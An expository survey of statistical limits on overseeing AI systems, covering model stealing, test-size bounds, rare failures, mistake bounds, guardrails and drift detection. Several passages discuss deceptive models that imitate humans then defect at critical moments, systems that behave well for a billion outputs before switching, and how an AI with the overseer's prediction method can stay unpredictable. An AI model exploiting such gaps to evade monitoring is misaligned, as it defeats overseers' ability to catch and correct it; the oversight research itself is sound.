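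Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, prove that a learner who can choose the prefixes can learn a large family of models, those with *low rank*. For each prefix length, a model defines a table with a row for every possible prefix and a column for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation after that prefix. The model has low rank if every row in a table is a weighted sum of the same small set of reference rows. In the example with the secret positions, the probabilities after a prefix depend only on whether the count so far is odd or even, so each table has at most two different rows and its rank is at most 2.

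Their algorithm has four main parts:

1. For each prefix length, find a few reference prefixes whose rows can be combined to approximate every other row. The weights in these combinations must stay small, so that they do not magnify errors.
2. Estimate the probabilities of the next token after each reference prefix.
3. Add each possible token to each reference prefix, and find the weights that express the result in terms of the reference prefixes one token longer.
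4. To generate an output, start with the weights for the empty prefix. Use the current weights to compute the next token's probabilities, pick a token, update the weights and repeat.

Without correction, this procedure would fail on long outputs because small errors in the weights can multiply at every step. Liu and Moitra correct the estimate after each token by replacing it with the closest one that meets certain constraints. They measure closeness by relative entropy, and under that measure the correction keeps errors from compounding. The number of queries then grows only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size, the output length and 1/ε. That number can still be very large, and the theorem does not give a specific figure that an overseer could use for planning.

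Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for similar structure in real language models. They examined tables of logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities, and found that these tables had approximately low rank in a wide range of modern models. They could also generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

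*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), a later paper by the same researchers, proves that an efficient algorithm can learn any model whose logits are close enough to low rank. When they ran a simplified version of the algorithm on a very small story-writing model, the learned model wrote readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

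There are two obstacles to using this theorem to audit a commercial model. The algorithm needs the scores of all possible next tokens after any prefix, but services that report token probabilities typically give only the top few. The theorem also requires the approximation error to fall much faster with rank than it did in OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters. In that model, the average error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving the error would require a rank about a thousand times larger.

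### Counting software tests and input changes

Engineers have used the finite-class bound to decide when to stop testing ordinary software. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, wanted to know how many random tests it takes before further tests stop reaching new parts of a program. They record each test as a list of yes-or-no answers, one for each statement in the code, depending on whether the test ran it. A learner then looks for a rule that describes which statements always run and which never do. For s statements there are 3ˢ such rules, since each statement can be in either group or in neither, and the number of tests is

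n = (s ln 3 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

This formula gives the 752 examples for a conjunction of 30 features. It has ε in place of ε² because a single contradicting test is enough to reject a wrong rule. For a small program that classifies triangles and has 16 blocks of code, it gives 199 tests when ε and δ are both 0.1.

The researchers tried the bound on 7,198 Java classes from open-source projects, leaving out the 4.7 per cent on which the test generator failed. In 99.7 per cent of the remaining classes, doubling the number of tests raised the share of statements covered by no more than ten percentage points. Results were almost the same for the share of artificially inserted faults detected. The researchers also recorded 2,400 runs of an autonomous driving system in the CARLA simulator. In the 32 files they analysed, samples of the size given by the bound covered practically the same code as all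 2,400 runs.

Doubling a test set is a weak check, because both sets would probably miss code that runs once in a million tests. In the triangle program, the researchers drew each side at random from 1 to 10, so an equilateral triangle had a probability of one in 100, and the first one appeared in test 112. If the sides ranged from 1 to 100, the bound would still be 199 tests, but the probability would fall to one in 10,000, and 199 tests would miss an equilateral triangle 98 per cent of the time. This kind of code coverage has little value for a neural network, since nearly every input runs the same code.

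Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, count deliberate changes to the input instead of random tests. Their example is a model that estimates a falling droplet's speed from a video. The right answer depends on how far the droplet moves in the picture, the scale of a ruler beside it and the frame rate. If a tester relabels the ruler so that each mark stands for twice the distance, a model that uses the ruler should output twice the speed. If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring only the ruler or the entire video.

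To work out how many changes are necessary, Khanbayov and colleagues assume that the reported speed is proportional to v₁^θ₁ · v₂^θ₂ · v₃^θ₃, where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the three inputs. An exponent of zero means that the model ignores that input. If the tester multiplies the inputs by a₁, a₂ and a₃, and the reported speed changes by a factor r, then

ln r = θ₁ ln a₁ + θ₂ ln a₂ + θ₃ ln a₃

Each change to the input gives one equation, and there are three unknown exponents, so the tester needs at least three independent changes. Multiplying the ruler's scale by ten instead of two gives the same equation. In general, a tester needs at least as many independent changes as there are inputs.

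Khanbayov and colleagues also calculated how well a model could do without looking at the ruler. Their test showed the ruler equally often at its true scale, half that scale and double that scale, so a model that always gave the same scale could be right at most a third of the time. Two Qwen models got none of 243 questions right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got one of 240. Nearly all their answers were round values, 0.5 or 1 millimetre per mark, but the true scale was 1.5875. When the researchers told the same models to ignore the video and always report the true scale, each got exactly a third of the questions right. A higher score on this test therefore doesn't prove that a model reads the ruler.

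Only one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, went through all three kinds of change. Halving the ruler's scale implied an exponent of 0.33 for that input, and doubling it implied −0.31, while a model that used the ruler properly would have an exponent of 1. No single exponent fits both results, so this model does not follow the assumed formula, and an overseer cannot use three changes to identify which inputs it uses.

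### Rare outputs

Total variation distance gives a rare catastrophic error the same weight as a harmless error of equal probability. Suppose one system gives dangerous instructions once in 1,000 answers, and another is identical except that it refuses in those cases. The distance between them is 0.001, so a learner that guarantees an error of at most ε = 0.1 could return either system as its estimate of the other. If the overseer had specified the dangerous behaviour in advance, about 3,000 observations without a failure would rule out that failure rate. Learning the distribution of just the next token to within 0.0001, a tenth of the failure rate, would take on the order of 3 trillion observations.

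A stricter measure of error does not solve the problem. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to an estimate is infinite if the estimate gives zero probability to any output the system can produce. Canonne points out that, without strong assumptions, no finite number of observations can guarantee that the observed frequencies have a finite divergence, because some possible outputs may be too rare to have appeared. Adding a small constant to every output's count avoids the zeros, but the estimated probability of an output that never appeared then depends on the constant the overseer chose.

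The Good-Turing estimate is also too coarse for very rare outputs. An error of 0.025 is small if the missing mass is 0.9 but huge if it is one in a million. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator can achieve a given relative accuracy for every distribution, however many observations it uses. They construct pairs of distributions that can produce identical observations even though the missing mass is 1.4 times as large for one as for the other. The probability of identical observations does not vanish as the sample grows. Good-Turing does achieve relative accuracy when the probabilities of outputs, ranked from most to least likely, decline slowly enough, for instance as a power law. An overseer who wants to estimate the total probability of very rare outputs therefore has to assume something about how those probabilities decline, as Jones and colleagues did when they extended a straight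 line from their ten riskiest queries.

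## Predicting the next output: bounds on total error

The observation counts for learning an output distribution assume that every observation comes from the same source. An overseer can avoid that assumption by predicting each output, seeing it and then updating. The inputs may come in any order, from users whose habits change or from an attacker who picks the hardest ones. The guarantee is a *total-error bound*, which limits the sum of all the prediction errors the overseer will ever make but not when they occur.

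### Majority vote

Suppose an overseer has a list of N candidates, one of which behaves exactly like the real system, and each candidate always gives the same output to the same input. The overseer repeats three steps:

1. For a new input, work out what every remaining candidate would output.
2. Predict the most common answer.
3. See the real output and cross off every candidate that got it wrong.

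The overseer predicts the most common answer among the remaining candidates. When that prediction is wrong, at least as many candidates gave the predicted answer as gave the right one, so at most half the list remains after the wrong candidates are removed. The true candidate is never removed, so the overseer makes at most log₂(N) mistakes, or 10 for a list of 1,024 candidates, no matter how many predictions it makes or who chooses the inputs.

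In the earlier neural network example, with 2 to the power of 128 billion candidates, the limit is 128 billion mistakes. If a service gave a billion yes-or-no answers a day, an overseer could mispredict every one for the first 128 days without exceeding the limit.

The limit log₂(N) depends only on the number of candidates, and it can be far too high. *Littlestone's dimension*, introduced by Nick Littlestone in 1988, also accounts for how the candidates differ. It can be described as a game in which an opponent picks each input, waits for the overseer's yes-or-no prediction and declares it wrong. The opponent can continue only while some candidate agrees with every answer declared so far. The dimension d is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force, however the overseer predicts. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*,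 define it as the depth of the largest complete tree in which each node is an input, its two branches are the two answers, and every path matches some candidate. A tree of depth d has 2ᵈ paths and each needs its own candidate, so d is at most log₂(N).

Littlestone's algorithm makes at most d mistakes. For each input, it splits the remaining candidates by their answers and predicts the answer of the group with the larger dimension. The two groups cannot both have dimension d, because joining their trees under the new input would make a tree of depth d + 1. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining candidates.

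Suppose there are a million possible inputs and a million candidates, each of which fails on a different input. Then log₂(N) is about 20, but d is 1. The overseer predicts "no failure" until the first failure, which identifies the candidate.

In other cases, dropping the i.i.d. assumption makes prediction much harder. Suppose a system fails whenever some number between 0 and 1, computed from the input, exceeds an unknown threshold. With i.i.d. inputs, 299 observations are enough to predict failures with an error rate of at most 1 per cent on later inputs, with 95 per cent confidence. Without that assumption, an opponent who always picks a value between the highest known safe one and the lowest known failing one can make every prediction wrong. The dimension is infinite, so no total-error bound exists.

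### Weighing the candidates

When a system draws its outputs at random, even the true candidate will sometimes give a low probability to the next output, so crossing off candidates doesn't work. A Bayesian overseer instead gives each candidate a weight and predicts with the weighted average of their probabilities. After each output, the overseer multiplies every candidate's weight by the probability it gave to that output, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

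Let w be the weight of the true candidate at the start, and suppose first that the system is deterministic. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the probabilities that the weighted average gave to the outputs that then occurred. Their product is the probability it gave to the whole sequence. This is at least w, because the true candidate gave the sequence a probability of 1. Taking logarithms gives

Σ −ln qₜ ≤ ln(1/w)

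The probability given to wrong outputs at step t is 1 − qₜ, which is never more than −ln qₜ. Over all time, these probabilities therefore add up to at most ln(1/w). If the overseer always predicts the most likely output, qₜ is at most one half whenever it makes a mistake, so each mistake adds at least ln 2 to the sum of −ln qₜ. Since that sum is at most ln(1/w), the overseer makes at most ln(1/w)/ln 2 = log₂(1/w) mistakes. With N equally weighted candidates, this is again log₂(N).

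Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, gives the version for random systems. The squared differences between the predicted and the true probabilities add up, on average, to at most ln(1/w). It follows that the expected number of predictions that are off by more than ε for some output is at most

ln(1/w) / ε²

If w is one in a million and ε is 0.1, the bound is 1,382 poor predictions. With equal weights, it has the same form as the number of observations needed to choose among known candidates from i.i.d. data, and the two numbers are similar. But with i.i.d. data the overseer knows that the estimate is good after making that many observations, whereas here the 1,382 poor predictions may be scattered over any length of time.

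Nobody can predict a random system perfectly. If an ideal predictor that knew the system would make L mistakes on average, Hutter shows that the Bayesian overseer makes at most

D + √(4LD + D²)

more, where D is ln(1/w). Suppose the ideal predictor would make 10,000 mistakes in 50,000 predictions. With w at one in a million, the overseer makes at most about 757 more. For a deterministic system L is zero and the formula gives 2 ln(1/w), about 39 per cent above log₂(1/w). The formula is looser because it holds for any way of scoring errors between 0 and 1, and not only for counting mistakes.

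### The shortest program

These bounds require the list of candidates to include the real system. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a list of everything a computer could produce. Each candidate's weight w is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities, called its *Kolmogorov complexity*. Since ln(1/w) is then K ln 2, the bound on total error grows with the real system's K.

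For a deterministic system that outputs bits, Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, proves two limits on the expected number of mistakes:

- ln 2 · K + c, or about 0.69K + c, if the predictor guesses each bit at random with its own predicted probabilities;
- 2 ln 2 · K + c, or about 1.39K + c, if it always picks the likelier bit.

The argument about qₜ lowers the second limit to K + c. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) explains that roughly K mistakes is the best anyone can expect, because one bit of output reveals at most one bit about the system. Longer outputs could reveal more, but in the worst case they do not.

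The constant c depends on the programming language used to measure K, and it can be large. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that, for any particular sequence, two languages can give complexities that differ by any amount. The claim that a system has a short description therefore means little until someone specifies the language.

Solomonoff's predictor is also impossible to build. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. For any predictor that a computer can run, a second program can run that predictor at each step and output a bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns this sequence, although the second program is only a few lines longer than the predictor. To produce such a sequence, an AI system needs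 a copy of the overseer's prediction method but no information about the overseer's actual predictions.

The proof also applies to any procedure that approximates Solomonoff's predictor ever more closely and uses a computable rule to decide when to stop. As Sterkenburg notes, such a rule makes the approximation an ordinary computable predictor.

### Bounded programs and neural networks

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, written at the interpretability company Goodfire, derives bounds for predictors that a computer could run in principle. The first covers all programs up to a fixed length that run within fixed limits on time and memory. The overseer weighs them by Bayes' rule. The total error, measured in bits as Σ −log₂ qₜ, is on average at most

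(total error of any one program on the list) + (length of that program)

The real system no longer has to be on the list, as long as some short, fast program predicts it well. Changing the programming language adds only the length of a translator to the program's length, provided the new time and memory limits are large enough to run the translator.

The second bound replaces programs with the settings of a neural network. All settings within some region start out equally likely. Choose any one setting and a tolerance, and consider the volume of settings that give nearly the same predictions on every possible input. The total error is at most the chosen setting's own error, plus the tolerance for each prediction, plus

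log₂(volume of the whole region / volume of the near-equivalent settings)

If each of 8 billion parameters had to be accurate to within a thousandth of its range, the last term would be about 80 billion bits. A parameter that could take any value without affecting the predictions would add nothing, so a network with many such parameters has a much lower limit than its size suggests.

Bushnaq's example is a classifier trained on photographs of animals outdoors and then used on photographs taken indoors. The usual theory of Bayesian learning in neural networks assumes i.i.d. data and is of little use in this case, whereas the new bound covers both kinds of photograph. However, the new bound requires the near-equivalent settings to agree on all inputs, not just on average, which makes their volume smaller and the limit on total error higher. The bound also doesn't determine which photographs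 the errors fall on, so a classifier that made few errors outdoors could make most of the permitted ones indoors.

Both methods are computable, but they can require an impractical amount of computation. The first has to run every program up to the length limit, so a limit of 300 bits means up to about 2³⁰¹ programs. The second averages over all possible settings of the network, while developers train a single setting by gradual adjustment. Bushnaq also leaves open how large the volumes are in real networks, though a sampling method that researchers use for a related quantity might provide estimates.

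### Few errors, possibly late

A system with a short description can remain unpredictable in practice, and a cipher is the simplest example. Suppose a system outputs the bits that a good encryption program generates from a secret 256-bit key. An overseer who knew the program and could try every key would make at most 256 mistakes by predicting each bit by majority vote among the keys that fit the output so far. But nobody can try 2²⁵⁶ keys, and if the cipher is as strong as cryptographers believe, every predictor that is feasible to run will be wrong about half the time for as long as it runs.

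A trained language model may also have a much shorter description than its weights. If the training run is exactly repeatable, the training code, the data and the random seed determine the weights. For an overseer who already has the data, the description could be just the code and the seed. With a megabyte of code, the limit would fall from 128 billion mistakes to about 8 million. But the overseer would have to search through all programs of that length to find the description, and repeat the model's training to predict its outputs.

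Even with unlimited computing power, a limit on total error does not guarantee that the errors will end soon. Consider a system that behaves well for the first billion outputs and badly after that. Its program is only slightly longer than that of a system that always behaves well, because the only extra number it needs is the switching point. Specifying an arbitrary switching point within the first billion outputs takes about 30 bits, which adds about 21 to Solomonoff's limit on total error. The predictor will get the first bad output wrong after making almost no errors for a billion outputs.

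Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, calculate the probability that Solomonoff's predictor assigns to such a break. After n identical outputs, the probability of a different output is 2⁻ᴷ⁽ⁿ⁾ up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. This probability is tiny after both 982,093 and 1,000,000 outputs, but it is higher after 1,000,000 because a shorter program can print a round number.

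Chernov and colleagues examine what past outputs say about later errors. After l outputs, the expected future error is at most

(K(system | past outputs) + K(l)) · ln 2 + c

where the first term is the length of the shortest program for the system when the past outputs are available as input. Suppose a system sends the same 512-by-512-pixel colour picture again and again. The picture contains up to 6.3 million bits, so the original limit permits millions of errors. After one picture the first term is close to zero, because a program only has to copy what it has already received. For the system that switches, the past reveals nothing about the switching point. Those 30 bits stay in the formula until the switch, and an overseer cannot calculate the formula to find out that they are there.

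A total-error bound gives a guarantee for a randomly chosen moment. If an overseer makes at most 100 mistakes in a million predictions, a prediction picked at random has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong. This guarantee doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the moment. The bound also treats all mistakes alike. Hutter's bounds assume that the loss from each error is between 0 and 1, so if one error can be a million times as harmful as an ordinary one, the limit on total loss is a million times as high. In the earlier case, where any one of a million inputs might be the one that fails, the overseer's only mistake is not predicting the failure.

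If no candidate matches the system, w is zero and ln(1/w) is infinite. Suppose a system fails once in 100 outputs, and the overseer's only candidates are failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 10. If the two start with equal weight, then after 1,000 outputs with 10 failures, the lower rate has about 10²⁵ times the weight of the higher one. The overseer becomes more and more certain of a rate that is ten times too low. Sterkenburg shows that a relative guarantee still holds for every sequence. The total of −ln qₜ exceeds that of any candidate by at most ln(1/w), where w is now that candidate's starting weight. But if the best candidate on the list keeps making errors, the overseer may too.

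### Asking for help when candidates disagree

Someone who must avoid even a single bad error can try to act only when all plausible models agree. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies this idea to a program that takes over a task from a human and cannot start again after a mistake. The program keeps a weighted list of models of the human. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks the human what to do. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the program takes the first action with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.2.

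The researchers prove an upper limit on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the human had acted throughout. They also prove that the questions quickly become rarer. Both results require the list to include the true model of the human. The researchers are mainly concerned about a model on the list that pursues goals of its own, imitates the human well enough to gain weight, and then gives a false prediction at a critical moment.

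Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the discussion of the post that the number of questions could be enormous. Suppose there are N models, one of them right, and N decisions. On one decision, which nobody knows in advance, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different wrong model rejects the right action and all the other models recommend it. Every decision splits the models N − 1 to one, so the program can't tell which decision is the dangerous one and has to ask about all N. Majority vote would make only one mistake, on the decision where the mistake is catastrophic. The number of questions therefore grows like 1/w, whereas a total-error bound grows like ln(1/w). Christiano thought that w for a model of a human was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, which would give 1/w more than 30 trillion digits.

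Cohen agreed that the number of questions could not grow more slowly than this in the worst case, and said that the bound he had proved was even higher. He expected far fewer questions in practice, because most wrong models would fail on the same early observations, so each answer would eliminate a large share of them. Only the deliberately deceptive models would remain, and the number of questions would then depend on their weight relative to the true model's. These models might also all deceive at the same few important moments, in which case one question would expose many of them.

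Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, turned the comparison of weights into a rule for the case with two actions and a deterministic human. It assumes that the true model has a weight of at least w and that all the deceptive models together have at most m. The program adds up the original weights of the surviving models on each side. It acts if one side leads by more than m or if the other side is empty, and asks otherwise. A lead of more than m cannot be due to the deceptive models alone, so the honest ones would have made the same choice. While the surviving weight is much larger than m, each question removes about half of it. After that, at most about m/w models are left, and each question removes at least one. The total is roughly

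log₂(1/m) + m/w

With m at one in 1,000 and w at one in a million, that is about 1,000 questions instead of a million.

Christiano accepted this for deterministic humans and expected something like (m/w)² for random ones. He still doubted that m/w was small. If the models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if an honest one needed 100 bits more than a deceptive one, which would make m/w around 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰. Cohen's best guess was that honest models are shorter, because a deceptive model has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a part of a program is not always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate a much longer one and run it. The model of the human might be the longer one.

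Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure m/w. Another participant thought most of the danger came from differences between real training and Bayesian updating, which the proofs do not cover.

### Bounding the harm from plausible theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar principle to check an AI system's actions one at a time. The candidates are theories of the world, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. A guardrail blocks the action if this probability is too high under a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic.

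With i.i.d. data, the guardrail multiplies each theory's current weight by the probability of harm that theory predicts, and uses the theory with the largest product. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, this theory predicts at least as high a probability of harm as the true theory does. As data accumulate, the true theory's weight approaches 1, so another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm. The theorem does not give the number of observations required, so an overseer cannot tell whether the guarantee already applies.

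Without i.i.d. data, the true theory may never come to dominate, but its weight is unlikely to fall far below its starting value, w. The chance that it ever falls below δw is at most δ, because the reciprocal of the weight does not rise on average and so seldom grows to 1/δ times its starting value. The betting method for stopping a test early relies on a similar argument.

This gives an upper limit on the probability of harm that holds at all times with probability 1 − δ. The limit is the largest product of a theory's weight and its predicted probability of harm, divided by δw. Because δw is so small, the limit is usually too high to be useful. For example, if w is 0.001 and δ is 0.05, a theory with a weight of 1 per cent that gives harm a probability of 1 produces a limit of 200, but a probability can never be more than 1.

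The other version ranks the theories from highest to lowest weight. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts. If α is below δw, the true theory is always among those kept, with probability at least 1 − δ. In the same example, α has to be below one in 20,000, so an action can be blocked because of even a very implausible theory.

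Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a small simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and the rewards depended on ten unknown yes-or-no values, which makes 1,024 possible theories. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the game. With a very low α, the guardrail blocked nearly everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At values of α in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged over all the theories.

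For large α, the guardrail overestimated harm more often than the theorem guarantees. But the overestimates came from the safer actions, and it usually underestimated the harm of actions with a 50 per cent chance of an explosion. A high share of overestimates is therefore poor evidence that a guardrail won't underestimate the harm of dangerous actions.

The permitted risk per action also has to be far below the acceptable risk for a whole run. Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, the agent died often when the guardrail allowed actions with up to a 10 per cent chance of an explosion. Twenty-five actions with a 10 per cent chance each have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one explosion.

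The method can help when someone might tamper with the records of harm. One theory may predict when harm happens and another when harm is recorded. The two fit the data equally well until the recording first fails, so earlier observations cannot be used to tell which is right. A low enough α probably keeps both in the group until then, and if tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

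Applying any of this to a language model is a long way off. Bengio and colleagues list unsolved problems, including computing the weights, finding the pessimistic theory quickly, turning a written description of harm into a probability, and correcting for errors if a neural network does the calculations. The starting weight is another obstacle, because for one setting among 2 to the power of 128 billion, α would have to be so small that almost any theory could block an action.

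### Whether anyone can calculate a mistake bound

Spelda and Stritecky ask whether an overseer could use Littlestone's dimension to predict how many mistakes a language model will make when given a request it should refuse. They represent each response as the set of vocabulary tokens it contains, and the safe responses as a class of such sets. As the language model writes, it decides whether each token belongs to the right safe response, and each wrong decision counts as a mistake. The dimension of the class is the smallest number of mistakes that any method can guarantee not to exceed.

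Calculating that dimension is hard. Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2017 that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it to within a constant factor, unless a widely held assumption about the difficulty of certain logic problems is false. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that alignment can be unpredictable in this sense. They also see an advantage, because attackers without access to the safe responses cannot calculate the dimension either, so they cannot easily plan how to break the model's alignment.

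The mathematical result is sound, but we can conclude little from it about real language models. It rules out a fast method that works for every class, but some classes are easy. For example, we can work out by hand that the class with a million candidates that each fail on one input has dimension 1. Nobody has shown that the safe responses of an actual model form a hard class.

The learner in the theorem also finds out after every token whether it was right and rules out candidates accordingly, but a language model gets no such correction while writing an answer. An answer can also differ from a particular safe response and still be safe, since a refusal can be worded in many ways. A record of which tokens occur leaves out their order, which can determine whether a sentence recommends something or warns against it.

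The dimension describes the best possible learner facing the worst possible sequence. Knowing it would give an overseer a lower limit on the errors a language model might make in the worst case, but no upper limit on the errors it will make in use. The overseer can estimate errors in use by sampling, whatever the dimension.

Attackers do not need the dimension either, because they can try many wordings and keep the ones that work. Spelda and Stritecky themselves cite automated searches for text that makes a model answer harmful requests, and report that the text they find often works on other models too.

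## When the system or its use changes over time

A failure rate measured in June applies to the system that ran in June and the people who used it then. If either changes, the system's outputs may follow a different pattern, and old observations can mislead no matter how many there are. Statisticians call change over time *non-stationarity*. This section covers changes that come from outside the system, such as a new model version or a new group of users. A system whose own outputs alter its later inputs raises further problems.

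### How old observations become misleading

An operator can change a system's behaviour without changing the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* lists three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Faults in the surrounding software can also change a system's behaviour. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

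New users can raise the failure rate even if the system stays the same. Suppose a system fails on one in 100 medical questions and one in 10,000 others. If 1 per cent of questions are medical, it fails about once in 5,000 answers. If a hospital signs up and that share rises to 20 per cent, it fails about once in 480 answers. An overseer who keeps sending the same test prompts will see no difference.

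### The best number of past observations

An overseer who monitors a changing system can use only recent observations, but then has fewer of them. Suppose the overseer estimates the current failure rate from the last n observations, and the rate moves by at most Δ from one observation to the next. The estimate has two sources of error:

- The sampling error is typically at most 1/(2√n), which is the standard error when the rate is one half.
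- The error from change is at most about Δn/2. The rate i observations ago may have differed from the current one by iΔ, and the average of these differences over the window is about Δn/2.

The total is therefore at most about

1/(2√n) + Δn/2

For a Δ of 10⁻⁵, which allows the rate to move by one percentage point in 1,000 observations, this gives:

| Observations used | Sampling error | Error from change | Total |
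|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.0005 | 0.051 |
| 1,360 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.500 | 0.502 |

The total is smallest when n = (1/(2Δ))^(2/3), or about 1,360, where it equals ¾(2Δ)^(1/3), or 0.0204. Even with a log of 100 million outputs, an overseer using this method cannot get below this error. Halving it would require the rate to change eight times more slowly.

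Faster testing helps if the rate changes with elapsed time. If the rate moves by at most 0.01 a day, Δ is 10⁻⁵ at 1,000 observations a day and 10⁻⁷ at 100,000, and the smallest error falls from 0.020 to 0.0044. An overseer who can finish a test within an hour has little need to worry about gradual change during the test, but still has to account for change afterwards.

Gradual change also limits what an overseer can learn from a test with no failures. If the current rate is p, the worst case is that it has been rising by Δ with every observation. The system then had no failures at all until p/Δ observations ago, and the expected number of failures since then is p²/(2Δ). The chance of seeing none is about e^(−p²/(2Δ)), which falls to 5 per cent when p is about √(6Δ). With a Δ of 10⁻⁵, the overseer cannot rule out a current rate of just under one in 129, even after an endless run without failures.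 To rule out a rate of one in 1,000, the overseer has to know that Δ is no more than about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. If Δ is at that limit, the test takes about 6,000 observations without a failure, twice as many as for a fixed system.

### Choosing the window from the data

The same trade-off applies to learning more than one rate. In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) describe the general result for a family of yes-or-no prediction rules. The family's *VC dimension*, ν, is the largest number of inputs to which its rules can give every possible combination of answers. If consecutive distributions differ by a total variation distance of at most Δ, learning from the last r observations gives a sampling error of order √(ν/r) and an error from change of order rΔ. The best r is of order (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), which leaves an error of order (νΔ)^(1/3). Mazzetto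 and Upfal credit this result to Long (1998) and note that no method can improve on it in general.

For a whole distribution over k outputs, the average sampling error is at most ½√(k/n), so the smallest total error bound becomes ¾(2kΔ)^(1/3). With 20 types of agent run and a Δ of 10⁻⁵, the bound is 0.055, reached with a window of about 3,700 runs. With Llama 3's 128,256 possible next tokens and the same Δ, the bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

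All these windows depend on Δ, which an overseer rarely knows. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm avoids the need for it:

1. Start with the most recent observation.
2. Compare the estimate from the last r observations with the estimate from the last 2r.
3. If the two differ by no more than chance could explain, double r and repeat.
4. If they differ by more, stop and use the last r.

The algorithm's error is provably within a constant factor of the best guarantee achievable with any window. The algorithm doesn't estimate the speed of change, and if nothing has changed, it uses about as much of the data as a method designed for a fixed system.

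However, the constant factor is large. For a single rate at 95 per cent confidence, a standard bound on the sampling error gives an allowed difference of about 0.51 at r = 1,024. The two estimates can never differ by more than 0.5, because the larger window contains the smaller one, so the algorithm would keep doubling even if the system had just gone from never failing to always failing. If the rate rose steadily by 10⁻⁵ per observation, the algorithm would settle on 32,768 observations and be off by about 0.16, eight times the smallest possible total error. In practice, an overseer would need a stricter threshold and would have to check by simulation how well it worked.

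*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) extends the approach to whole distributions. Its algorithm bounds the sampling error from the observations, so the overseer does not need to know how many outputs are possible. That number can change or be infinite.

A window of recent observations suits a system that changes gradually. When a provider replaces a model overnight, the old observations lose their value all at once, and the overseer needs to detect the replacement.

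### Why detecting a change takes fewer observations

Learning a distribution over k outputs takes on the order of k/ε² observations, but checking whether a system still matches a known reference takes only on the order of √k/ε². Checking takes fewer because the overseer can count matching pairs of observations instead of estimating the probability of each output. Suppose the reference gives all k outputs the same probability. Two observations then match with probability 1/k, and n observations form about n²/2 pairs, so matches start to appear when n is around √k. Any departure from equal probabilities makes matches more likely. At a total variation distance of ε from the reference, two observations match with probability at least (1 + 4ε²)/k.

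An overseer who has only samples from the earlier system, and no exact description of it, needs somewhat more. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, prove that the number needed from each system is on the order of the larger of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √k/ε². Their test counts how often each output occurs in the two samples, X times in one and Y times in the other, and adds up over all outputs that occurred

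((X − Y)² − X − Y) / (X + Y)

If the two systems are the same, each of the X + Y occurrences is equally likely to fall in either sample, and each term is zero on average. If they differ, the sum tends to be positive, and the test reports a difference when the sum exceeds a threshold. An output that occurs only once in the combined samples contributes zero, so all the evidence comes from repeated outputs. For one next token from Llama 3 and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives about 55,000 observations, ignoring a constant factor, compared with 3.2 million for learning the distribution.

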